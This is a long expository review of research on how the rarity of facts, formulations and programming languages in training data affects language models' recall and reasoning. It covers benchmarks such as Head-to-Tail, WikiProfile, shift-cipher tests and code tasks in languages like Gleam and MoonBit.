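OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training text, so for *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) could not count the relevant documents in it. They wrote 18,171 questions from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge, and ranked the subjects by popularity, using votes or views where possible and otherwise the number of facts or works on record. They then divided each ranking into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity.

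These thirds hold very different numbers of subjects because popularity is so uneven. Of about 7.5 million titles in the film database IMDb, 767 are in the head and 99.94% are in the tail. Each third got the same number of questions. The models had to answer briefly or reply "unsure".

| Share of answers (%) | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: right | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4: wrong | 23.3 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
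| GPT-4: unsure or blank | 36.4 | 46.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B): right | 16.2 | 13.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B): wrong | 30.3 | 33.0 | 38.6 |
| Llama 2 (70B): unsure or blank | 53.5 | 53.8 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 declined to answer more often as the subjects became more obscure, so it also gave fewer wrong answers. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, declined about half the time however obscure the subject was, and made more mistakes on the obscure ones. In some cases the models seem to have confused the subject with something more famous. When asked who wrote the book *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods.

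Accuracy on this test depends on a model's caution as well as its knowledge. Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT a new prompt whose solved example asked for the same kind of fact as the test question. Accuracy rose from 29.4% to 38.3% in the head and from 9.5% to 15.4% in the tail, while wrong answers increased by 7.5 points in the head and 9.7 in the tail. The new example contained none of the answers, so the model had earlier replied "unsure" to some questions it could answer.

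The popularity of the *relation* (birthplace, publisher, sister college) made no consistent difference. GPT-4 did better on common relations and ChatGPT on rare ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a relation's name usually makes clear what the question is asking for, and that the recorded rare relations often belong to famous subjects. He, Wang and Wang, however, found that rare relations were harder for T5 and LLaMA-2 models they had trained on Wikidata facts.

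### What a count leaves out

The weaknesses of string counts and page views apply to these studies too. Razeghi and colleagues, for example, counted numbers only when they were written as digits, so a page that spells out "twenty-three" added nothing to the count for 23.

A document count also doesn't separate repetition from variety. A fact on 10,000 pages is repeated often and appears in many different wordings and orders, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment the variety accounted for most of the effect.

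The larger problem is that Kandpal and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both scored answers to questions, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but failed to recall it. Sun and colleagues noted this, and used simple questions, brief answers and an "unsure" option to measure what a model knows as closely as they could.

### Stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues designed their benchmark, WikiProfile, to separate these two cases, using the tests of encoding and recall described earlier.

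From 10,000 Wikipedia pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro selected facts for which the preceding text allows only one answer but doesn't reveal it. It then wrote the questions and discarded any that a web search showed to be ambiguous. Researchers checked by hand the 237 facts for which all four leading models had failed at least one question and removed 43, leaving 2,150 facts.

One of the tested facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. The encoding test cuts the article off at the words "along with bassist", and the reversed questions ask which band Paterson formed with those three musicians.

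Thirteen models answered every question eight times without *thinking* (reasoning that a model generates before its final answer) and eight times with it, producing about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers, which could have favoured Google's models, but a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

The encoding test counts only answers without thinking, since a model might reason its way to a fact that it never stored. Every fact then gets one of five profiles for each model:

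| Profile (% of facts) | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3, 27B | Gemma 3, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor recalled | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure: encoded, never recalled | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall: encoded, recalled without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, recalled only that way | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
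| Inference: not encoded, but right with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro still fails to directly recall 26% of all the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 does the same for 34%. With thinking, these figures drop to 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 12% for GPT-5.

The gap is probably narrower than these numbers make it look, because the test for recall is stricter than the test for encoding. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 93% chance of answering each question correctly would recall only 75% of facts by this definition.

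Calderon and colleagues also broke the failures down by direction. Among the encoded facts that Gemini 3 Pro did not recall directly, it failed in both directions for only 23%, only on the reversed questions for 51%, and only on the direct questions for the rest. GPT-5's shares were almost the same, with 26% failing in both directions and 52% only on the reversed questions. Facts that the models store but can't reliably recall in either direction therefore make up about 6% of the total for Gemini 3 Pro and 9% for GPT-5.

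Larger models seem to be better at both encoding facts and recalling them. Calderon and colleagues compare sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, and conclude that scale improves encoding more than recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter models, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the larger model encodes far more of them. The share of encoded facts that the model recalls directly rises from about 6% to 47%, and it reaches 74% in Gemini 3 Pro.

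### Unpopular pages

Calderon and colleagues tested the effect of popularity by comparing facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Recall in this table is a share of the facts the model encodes, so it excludes facts the model never stored.

| Model | Encoded: popular / unpopular | Recalled directly: popular / unpopular | Recalled, thinking included: popular / unpopular |
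|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.3 / 95.8 | 82.5 / 61.2 | 93.8 / 81.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 / 90.7 | 77.8 / 52.9 | 93.8 / 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6 / 83.8 | 73.7 / 51.0 | 88.9 / 72.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 88.1 / 65.4 | 56.5 / 32.5 | 69.2 / 42.0 |

(These are the figures on the paper's charts. Its text gives Gemini 3 Pro an encoding gap of 99.5% to 94.5% and a recall gap of 84.6% to 63.3%, but on the charts those numbers belong to Gemini 3 Flash.)

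For Gemini 3 Pro, the encoding gap is 3.5 points and the recall gap is about 21. For GPT-5, they are about 8 and 25 points. Multiplying the encoding rate by the recall rate gives the share of all facts that a model directly recalls. For GPT-5, this is about 48% of the facts from unpopular pages (0.907 × 0.529) and 77% of those from popular ones. Raising GPT-5's encoding rate for unpopular facts to its rate for popular ones would increase the 48% to only 52%, while raising its recall rate in the same way would increase it to about 71%.

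GPT-5's problem with unpopular pages is therefore mostly recall. Smaller models also fail to encode many of the facts. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters encodes 74% of the popular facts and 50% of the unpopular ones, a slightly wider gap than it has in recall.

### Reversed questions and thinking

Models that learn "A is B" often cannot answer a question whose answer is A, an effect researchers call the *reversal curse*. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when the question reversed that order. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did clearly worse on reversed questions.

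Reversing the questions did little harm when they were multiple-choice. GPT-5 got 86% of the direct questions and 91% of the reversed ones, and nine of the thirteen models did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that a model holds the link in both directions and can recognise the answer even when it can't generate it. Recognition is also easier than recall because a model can find the right answer among four options by ruling out the other three. Still, a model that lacked the reverse link altogether seems unlikely to do better on reversed questions than on direct ones.

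Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons between versions close to Wikipedia's wording and more conversational ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, because they varied the wording of the training text, and these models may well have seen a Wikipedia fact in several versions during training.

Thinking let models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was worst. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points for unpopular pages and 11.3 for popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions fell from 9 points to 2.

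Recalling a fact like the name of Love and Money's bassist doesn't take several steps of logic, so it isn't obvious why thinking helps. Thinking made the models built for it more consistent across the eight attempts. That doesn't fit one possible explanation, which is that thinking makes answers more varied, so a right one turns up more often by luck.

Thinking recovered far fewer of the facts that models had not encoded, between 5% and 15%. Calderon and colleagues therefore think that it mostly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded, rather than work out answers from other facts. The low rate is also some evidence that the encoding test does more than sort facts by how well a model can guess them. If that were all it did, thinking should have recovered more of the facts that failed the test.

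The strongest models could recall between 10% and 20% of the facts only by thinking. Thinking is slow and costs money, and a model cannot reliably detect when a fact requires it.

### What this does to the 2022 reading

The counting studies' measurements still hold. Models answer questions about well-covered facts better, and they do worse when the documents are removed. But the explanation for these results has changed. In an August 2026 summary of their work, Calderon and colleagues argue that further gains in accuracy may come less from larger models or more data and more from better use of what models already store.

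The older explanation may well have been right for the models of 2022. The small versions of Gemma 3 fail to store many of the facts, and the same could have been true of BLOOM, though nobody ran this encoding test on it. A model that can't store most of the facts in its training data needs more capacity or more exposure to them, and recall becomes the main problem only when storage is nearly complete.

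The forecast of a quintillion parameters has held up poorly. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalls four-fifths of the facts it encodes from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages. The two tests use different questions, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the forecast did not allow for models getting better at rare facts by means other than adding parameters.

The two sets of results may be compatible. A few documents may be enough for a model to store a fact, while additional documents, with more varied wordings, could improve accuracy on questions by making the fact easier to recall. None of these studies tests this directly on a large model.

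The main limit of WikiProfile is that its facts come from Wikipedia, which is routinely included in training text. Calderon and colleagues chose it partly so that even small models would have encoded some of the facts. Their "unpopular" facts come from the opening paragraphs of little-read articles, many of which other websites copy or quote. By contrast, the unit of Tidemark's `gap` setting is on one page of its manual, and nobody has copied that page. A 96% encoding rate for unpopular Wikipedia pages doesn't show whether a model has stored that unit.

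### Beyond the encyclopedia

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for harder material in the web pages that a standard quality filter removes from training corpora. They used language models to search these pages for pairs that contradict each other. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. They kept a disagreement only if other reputable public sources, such as Wikipedia, supported both versions. The resulting benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions, each with at least two accepted answers.

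Thirty-two models answered the questions closed-book. An answer with nothing wrong in it counted as *complete* if it included every accepted version and *partial* if it included only some of them. Any other answer was a failure. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with more than a trillion parameters, did best, with complete answers to 52.4% of the questions and partial answers to 45.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were about two percentage points behind on complete answers. All three failed on less than 3% of the questions.

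Those low failure rates don't show that the models know nearly all obscure facts. Mother Teresa's birthday is not obscure, and the filtering guarantees that a reputable public source supports every accepted answer. The rare part of each question is usually the less common version of the answer, which the best models omit about half the time.

Document counts support this reading. Pan and colleagues counted the pages supporting each version in their corpus, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training text. An increase of one standard deviation in pages for the more common version was associated with about 10 points fewer failures. The same increase for the rarer version was associated with about 15 points more complete answers. The pattern that Kandpal and colleagues found in BLOOM therefore also appears in 2026 models, mostly for the rarer version in each disagreement.

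A partial answer is ambiguous, however, because a model might store both dates and give only the one it judges correct. Pan and colleagues show two cases in which thinking led a model to treat one version as the consensus and drop the other. In general, though, thinking helped the larger models. It raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, and lowered it by less than a point for the two smallest models in the Qwen3.5 family.

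Model size had a much larger effect in that family. Between the versions with 2 billion and 397 billion parameters, failures fell from 81% to 9% and complete answers rose from 2% to 32%. On 206 of the questions, none of the 32 models gave a complete answer.

Results also varied widely by subject. Averaged over all the models, 38.7% of answers were complete for people, organisations and events, against 12.0% for government and civic affairs and 6.2% for consumer products and services. In the last two fields, the models failed outright on about a third of the questions. Pan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia may be part of the reason, because developers often sample it repeatedly in training and it covers famous people far more thoroughly than product prices or vote counts.

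*LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a random sample of 1,000. Wikipedia had no article on 433 of the subjects. A web search found usable evidence for 311 of those. That evidence supported 57.6% of what the model had written, contradicted 0.6% and left 41.8% unsettled. For the subjects that Wikipedia does cover, the evidence supported 68.4% and contradicted 1.2%.

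So even a small model has some accurate knowledge of subjects outside Wikipedia, and very little of what it wrote was demonstrably false. But the model chose what to put in each article and could leave out whatever it couldn't recall. It doesn't have that choice when a user asks for a specific fact, such as the unit of the `gap` setting.

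## The same problem in a common and an uncommon formulation

Document counts can't separate rarity from the other ways in which questions differ. A paired test removes many of those differences by keeping the reasoning a problem requires and changing only how familiar its formulation is, for example by encoding a message in an unusual cipher instead of a popular one. A model that has learned a general method should do about equally well on both versions. A large gap suggests that its skill is partly specific to the version that was common in training. That conclusion is justified only if the unfamiliar version isn't also harder, and most arguments about these tests are about whether it is.

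### A cipher worked by hand

McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested GPT-4 and four other models from 2023 and 2024 on common and uncommon formulations of the same problem. Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping around from z to a. A shift of 13, called rot-13, is often used in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A shift of 12 works the same way, but rot-13 is over 100 times as common in web text.

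To decode a message, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract the shift, and add 26 if the result is below 1. The word "stay" becomes "fgnl" in rot-13 and "efmk" in rot-12:

| Decoded letter | From rot-13 | From rot-12 |
|---|---|---|
| s (19) | f: 6 − 13 = −7, and −7 + 26 = 19 | e: 5 − 12 = −7, and −7 + 26 = 19 |
| t (20) | g: 7 − 13 = −6, and −6 + 26 = 20 | f: 6 − 12 = −6, and −6 + 26 = 20 |
| a (1) | n: 14 − 13 = 1 | m: 13 − 12 = 1 |
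| y (25) | l: 12 − 13 = −1, and −1 + 26 = 25 | k: 11 − 12 = −1, and −1 + 26 = 25 |

Both versions take four subtractions and three additions of 26. But GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts in the C4 corpus, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, but its accuracy was also highest at 13.

Rot-13 could be easier than rot-12 because 13 is half of 26, so shifting forwards and shifting backwards give the same letter. A model that confuses the two directions still gets the right answer in rot-13, but in rot-12 the same mistake turns "efmk" into "qryw" instead of "stay". This can't explain why GPT-4 did well on shifts of 1 and 3 and almost always failed on 2.

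Pig Latin allows an even closer comparison. This children's code moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". The rule for words that begin with a vowel varies, and "and" may become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". McCoy and colleagues found 68, 46, 26 and 8 mentions of these four rules in the Pile, and added a fifth, "andsay", which had none. The rules differ only in words that begin with a vowel, and by one letter at most, yet models were generally more accurate at encoding sentences with the rules that had more mentions. The effect of the rule was statistically significant in four of the five models. GPT-4 got 42% right with the most common rule and 23% with a rare one.

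### Likely and unlikely answers

GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely sentence. It decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When reversing a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability a model gives an answer is proportional to how well the answer fits the cipher text multiplied by how probable it is in English. In one test the hidden sentence said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model rates "chanted" ten times as likely as "changed" from the letters alone, but "changed" is a hundred times as common in such sentences in English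 text. The product then favours "changed" by ten to one. A model that read the cipher perfectly would rate "changed" as impossible, so it wouldn't matter that the right sentence is unusual.

So a model relies more on which text is likely when it is less certain how to do a task, and it is less certain about tasks that are rare in its training data. The errors fit this account. For example, GPT-4 responded to one message encoded with a shift of 10 by quoting *Hamlet*.

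### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks. For example, models had to add numbers in base 9, predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judge whether chess openings were legal with the knights and bishops swapped.

In base 9 the digits go up to 8, and a carry is worth nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 25 in the usual base 10, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, write 2 and carry one ten, which gives 72. In base 9, twelve is one nine and three, so you write 3 and carry one, which gives 73. The procedure is the same, but language models' accuracy in some cases fell from nearly perfect in base 10 to nearly zero in base 9.

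Because a model might fail by ignoring the new rule, Wu and colleagues added a simple check to each task. In arithmetic, they asked for the next whole number, which after 18 in base 9 is 20. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the tasks themselves. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap on addition problems, but it remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the gains were levelling off.

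The changed versions may be harder in themselves. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by testing bases on both sides of 10. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. Base 16 needs six extra symbols, so if only difficulty mattered, the models should have done worse in it than in base 11. Wu and colleagues' music task is less convincing, because recalling a note from a melody in a different key may take two steps, finding the note in the usual key and then moving it, while the usual key takes only one.

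Models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, and those that did well on the usual versions mostly did well on the changed ones too. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on general methods and partly on ones specific to the usual conditions.

### What changed with reasoning models

The models in these two studies had little or no training in working through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to do that. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on a preview version of o1.

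With o1, most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. It got 100% right when forming acronyms from the first letters of words, and 99.9% on the rare version that uses second letters. Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the hidden sentences were less likely, it was better at rot-13 than at rot-12. Its accuracy also still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging on ciphers from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

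o1's thinking was also longer on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, although its accuracy was nearly the same as on the common versions. On the other three pairs of tasks, the length barely differed. So on at least some tasks, o1 was making up for unfamiliarity by thinking longer.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results with a much simpler puzzle. Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina and colleagues changed only the numbers, keeping them all at seven or below, and ran each version at least 30 times. GPT-4's accuracy was near zero with one set of numbers and near 100% with another.

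The versions are the same length and need the same step, so there is little reason for one to be harder than another. To check that the models could handle the parts of the problem, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening and asked easier questions, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has or how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original did well on these, and the large differences in accuracy between versions mostly disappeared.

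Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle became public in May 2024, solved the original almost every time but did badly on a closely related version that was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original was in its training data. As a test, they further trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on the original puzzle. The model went from almost never solving the original to solving it nearly every time, but it still failed on the related version.

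The version of the puzzle for reasoning models has male and female friends in place of the siblings. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 97% on a set of 500 competition problems, scored 59% on this version, and its accuracy varied widely with the numbers used. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94% on the competition problems and 0.3% on the puzzle. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less. The paper lists o3-mini among the models with strong variation in its introduction, but among those with weak variation in a later figure.

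This is good evidence that many models had not learned a general method for the puzzle, but it is only indirect evidence about rarity. All the numbers are small and common, and Nezhurina and colleagues didn't count how often each version occurs in any training text. Their evidence about exposure comes from the further training, which improved the model's performance far more on the version it had seen than on a closely related one.

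### New numbers in school problems

A similar claim about ordinary school mathematics has held up less well. GSM-Symbolic (2025) took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, and made 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. The paper reported that 25 models all did worse on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of those models. Their statistical model allows for some problems being harder than others and for the 50 variants of a problem not being independent. Only 8 of the 20 language models showed a significant change in accuracy.

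They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although the benchmark's developers had said the range did not increase significantly. After adjusting for number size, the drop was no longer significant in about half of the eight models. When the models wrote a Python function and left the arithmetic to a computer, number size no longer had a significant effect. In those cases the models seem to have had trouble with calculation rather than with understanding the problem. But larger numbers are also rarer in training text, so adjusting for number size may remove part of the effect of rarity along with the effect of harder arithmetic.

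These results weaken the claim that language models in general depend on the exact wording of familiar problems, but they don't refute it for every model. At the usual significance threshold, about one of the 20 models would show a significant change by chance, and eight did. For two of them, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Mathstral with 7 billion, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. A test built on only 100 original problems can also miss small drops. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the rerun doesn't settle how current models behave. It also has no bearing on Alice's puzzle, where accuracy swung from near zero to near 100%.

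### Rare words in familiar grammar

Grammar allows a cleaner version of the paired design, because a rule such as "these" taking a plural noun holds for every noun, however rare. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds an existing benchmark of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Each item is a pair of sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The new benchmark has 1,000 pairs of each kind at three levels of word frequency. At the most common level, the nouns, verbs and adjectives occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words. At the rarest, they occur between once in 6 million words and once in 60 million.

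The models assigned much lower probabilities to sentences with rare words, but they still gave the correct sentence the higher probability nearly as often. Across seven base models, including Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between sentences with the most common words and those with the rarest.

Most of the losses were on contrasts that depend on knowing a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is fine and "Splicers weren't flounced" is wrong, but a reader can tell only by knowing that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. Accuracy fell by 14 points on one kind of passive sentence. Performance held steady and sometimes improved when the sentence itself contained the evidence, as in "these" with a plural noun. Multiplication and birthdays differ in the same way, because a model can multiply by following a rule but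 has to memorize birthdays.

White and Arase also asked whether the rare sentences were simply confusing. Three native English speakers judged 720 pairs, including eight kinds on which the models had declined. On those eight kinds, people couldn't decide in 16% of cases with common words and 33% with the rarest ones. In the remaining cases, they chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three people had picked the intended sentence, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2, so confusing sentences account for perhaps a third of it. The small overall decline also remained after they matched sentences by length in tokens.

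In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in small models. They tested 16 models, each trained on either 10 million or 100 million words, and counted how often each test word appeared in the model's own training text instead of using a popularity proxy. Their meaning test starts with two correct sentences, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", and swaps the two nouns to make two wrong ones. Each noun appears in both a right and a wrong sentence, and the two nouns are about equally frequent, so a model can't pass by preferring common words or short sentences.

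A single sentence may not contain enough information to work out a word's meaning. Algayres and colleagues therefore replaced each test word with an invented one, "blick", showed a much larger model one training sentence containing it, and kept only the items for which that model then chose the correct test sentence. Accuracy on the meaning test still fell by 32 points from the most to the least frequent words in the models trained on 10 million words, and by 29 points in those trained on 100 million. Accuracy on grammatical agreement fell by 13 and 8 points, respectively.

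The models learned words with the same count better from the larger corpus, although those words made up a smaller share of it. This suggests that common text helped the models understand rare words. Adding one training sentence that contained the tested word before the test sentence raised accuracy on the meaning test by about five points for the rarest words, but lowered it for common ones.

Both studies found that rarity most damages knowledge about individual words. The size of the effect may differ because White and Arase's models were trained on vastly more text, in which even very rare English words may have occurred thousands of times. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) found a related pattern. Sharing words with the pre-training text mostly helped models on tasks that involve using language for a purpose. Replacing words without changing the meaning hurt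 models on these tasks and, to a lesser extent, on tests of grammar.

### Rare, or merely harder?

The uncommon versions in the earlier reasoning tests may still be harder in themselves. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on their tasks, and they note that people, too, do better on tasks they have practised. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could handle the changed rules given enough time, but didn't test this.

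Difficulty can also depend on the order of the information. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, rewrote mathematics problems so that the facts appeared in the order in which the solution uses them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 then generally solved more of them, and usually did slightly worse when the order was reversed. An unfamiliar formulation that also shuffles the facts would therefore be harder for a reason other than its rarity. This doesn't apply to the ciphers or to Alice's puzzle, whose paired versions give the information in the same order.

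Another way to meet the objection is to keep the test the same and change the training text. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on different corpora. They measured how well each corpus matched a benchmark by averaging −log₂ P(w) over the benchmark's words, where P(w) is word w's share of the corpus. A value one bit lower means that the benchmark's words are, on average, twice as common in the corpus. Across ten benchmarks, models did better when their corpus matched the benchmark more closely.

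The corpora also differed in quality and subject matter, so Kim and colleagues then filtered a single corpus, keeping the 20% to 80% of documents that best matched seven chosen benchmarks. Every model trained on 70 billion tokens. Accuracy on the seven rose by about 14 percentage points per bit of improvement in the match, while four other benchmarks showed no such trend. All the models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. The filter could still have selected documents for their subject matter as well as their wording. The models were small base models, and the experiment shows that exposure matters but not how much of any particular gap, such as the one between rot-13 and rot-12, it explains.

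### Problems that nobody had solved

Models that could only repeat their training text would be no use on open problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

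No training text contained the solution, so a model can solve a problem even when its solution is missing from the training data. In the terms of the paired tests, however, the formulation was very common. Mathematicians have written about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and the theory around it fills textbooks.

In one sense, the proof is a new combination of well-documented parts, because every step in a Lean proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The same is true of any proof that a person writes, and it doesn't explain how Claude found the right combination among an enormous number of wrong ones. The certificate establishes only that the steps are valid, so number theorists would have to judge whether the central ideas were new. Claude also wasn't confined to the most familiar notation, since Lean is much less common in training text than Python.

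The proof is strong evidence against any claim that models only recite, and it fits o1's earlier results, which suggested that longer reasoning can make up for a lack of familiarity. It provides little evidence about how often a 2026 model fails on an unfamiliar version of an easy task. A system working on a proof can try many routes and let the computer reject the bad ones, whereas most of the paired tests score a single answer with no such check. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible.

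Proofs also differ from arbitrary facts in that a model can derive them. With enough reasoning, a model can decode a rot-12 message or add in base 9 from the rules in the prompt, but it can't work out that Tidemark's `gap` setting is in seconds, because the programmer could just as well have chosen minutes.

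## The same programming problems in common and rare languages

Writing a program takes both reasoning and knowledge of arbitrary conventions, such as whether a function definition starts with `def`, `fn` or `function`. When researchers set the same problem in Python and in a rare language, both versions require much the same reasoning, but the rare language's conventions are unfamiliar to the model.

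Programming suits this kind of comparison for two more reasons. A computer can check each answer by running it on test inputs, so no person has to judge it. The code that programmers share publicly on sites such as GitHub can be used to estimate how popular each language is.

Repository counts are a rough proxy for the amount of training data. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, counted 21.5 million Python repositories. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, counted about 685,000 because they included only projects with a Python label. They wrote in an earlier abstract that their rare languages had 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python, and in the revised version that these languages had 340 to over 60,000 times fewer repositories. Like page views, repository counts are useful only for identifying large differences.

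The problems must also be the same in every language, and a popular test from the Chinese company Tencent shows what goes wrong otherwise. Elixir, a fairly uncommon language, came first of 20 in *AutoCodeBench*. According to Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, an article from the company of Elixir's creator, Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems, and 74.9% in C#, its next best language. But each language had its own problems, and Tencent's researchers had used a modest model to weed out the simple ones. That model was weak in rare languages, so it probably left many simple problems in. (The researchers suggest this themselves, in a passage that redfloatplane, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes.)

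### From Python to MoonBit

Giagnorio and colleagues used the same 736 problems in nine programming languages. They took 154 from HumanEval and 355 from MBPP, two standard sets of short exercises, and built a harder set of 227, McEval-Hard. Two of the languages, Gleam and MoonBit, were very new. Gleam's first stable version came out in March 2024, and MoonBit's compiler became available in December 2024. ChatGPT drafted the translations into these two languages, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Gleam's creator checked a sample of 50 and found no major issues.

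The models tested were GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters each) from Alibaba. All four are old by now. The training text of the OpenAI models ends in October 2023, and that of Qwen 2.5 Coder in March 2024. Alibaba has not published a date for Qwen 3. Each model received the function's description and opening line, without documentation, and tried every problem ten times. The table gives the share of attempts on McEval-Hard that passed all the tests.

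| Language | Repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3 | 86.4 | 72.6 | 64.7 |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 | 40.3 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 54.5 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8 | 84.0 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4 | 73.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3 | 52.1 | 33.0 | 28.2 |
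| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

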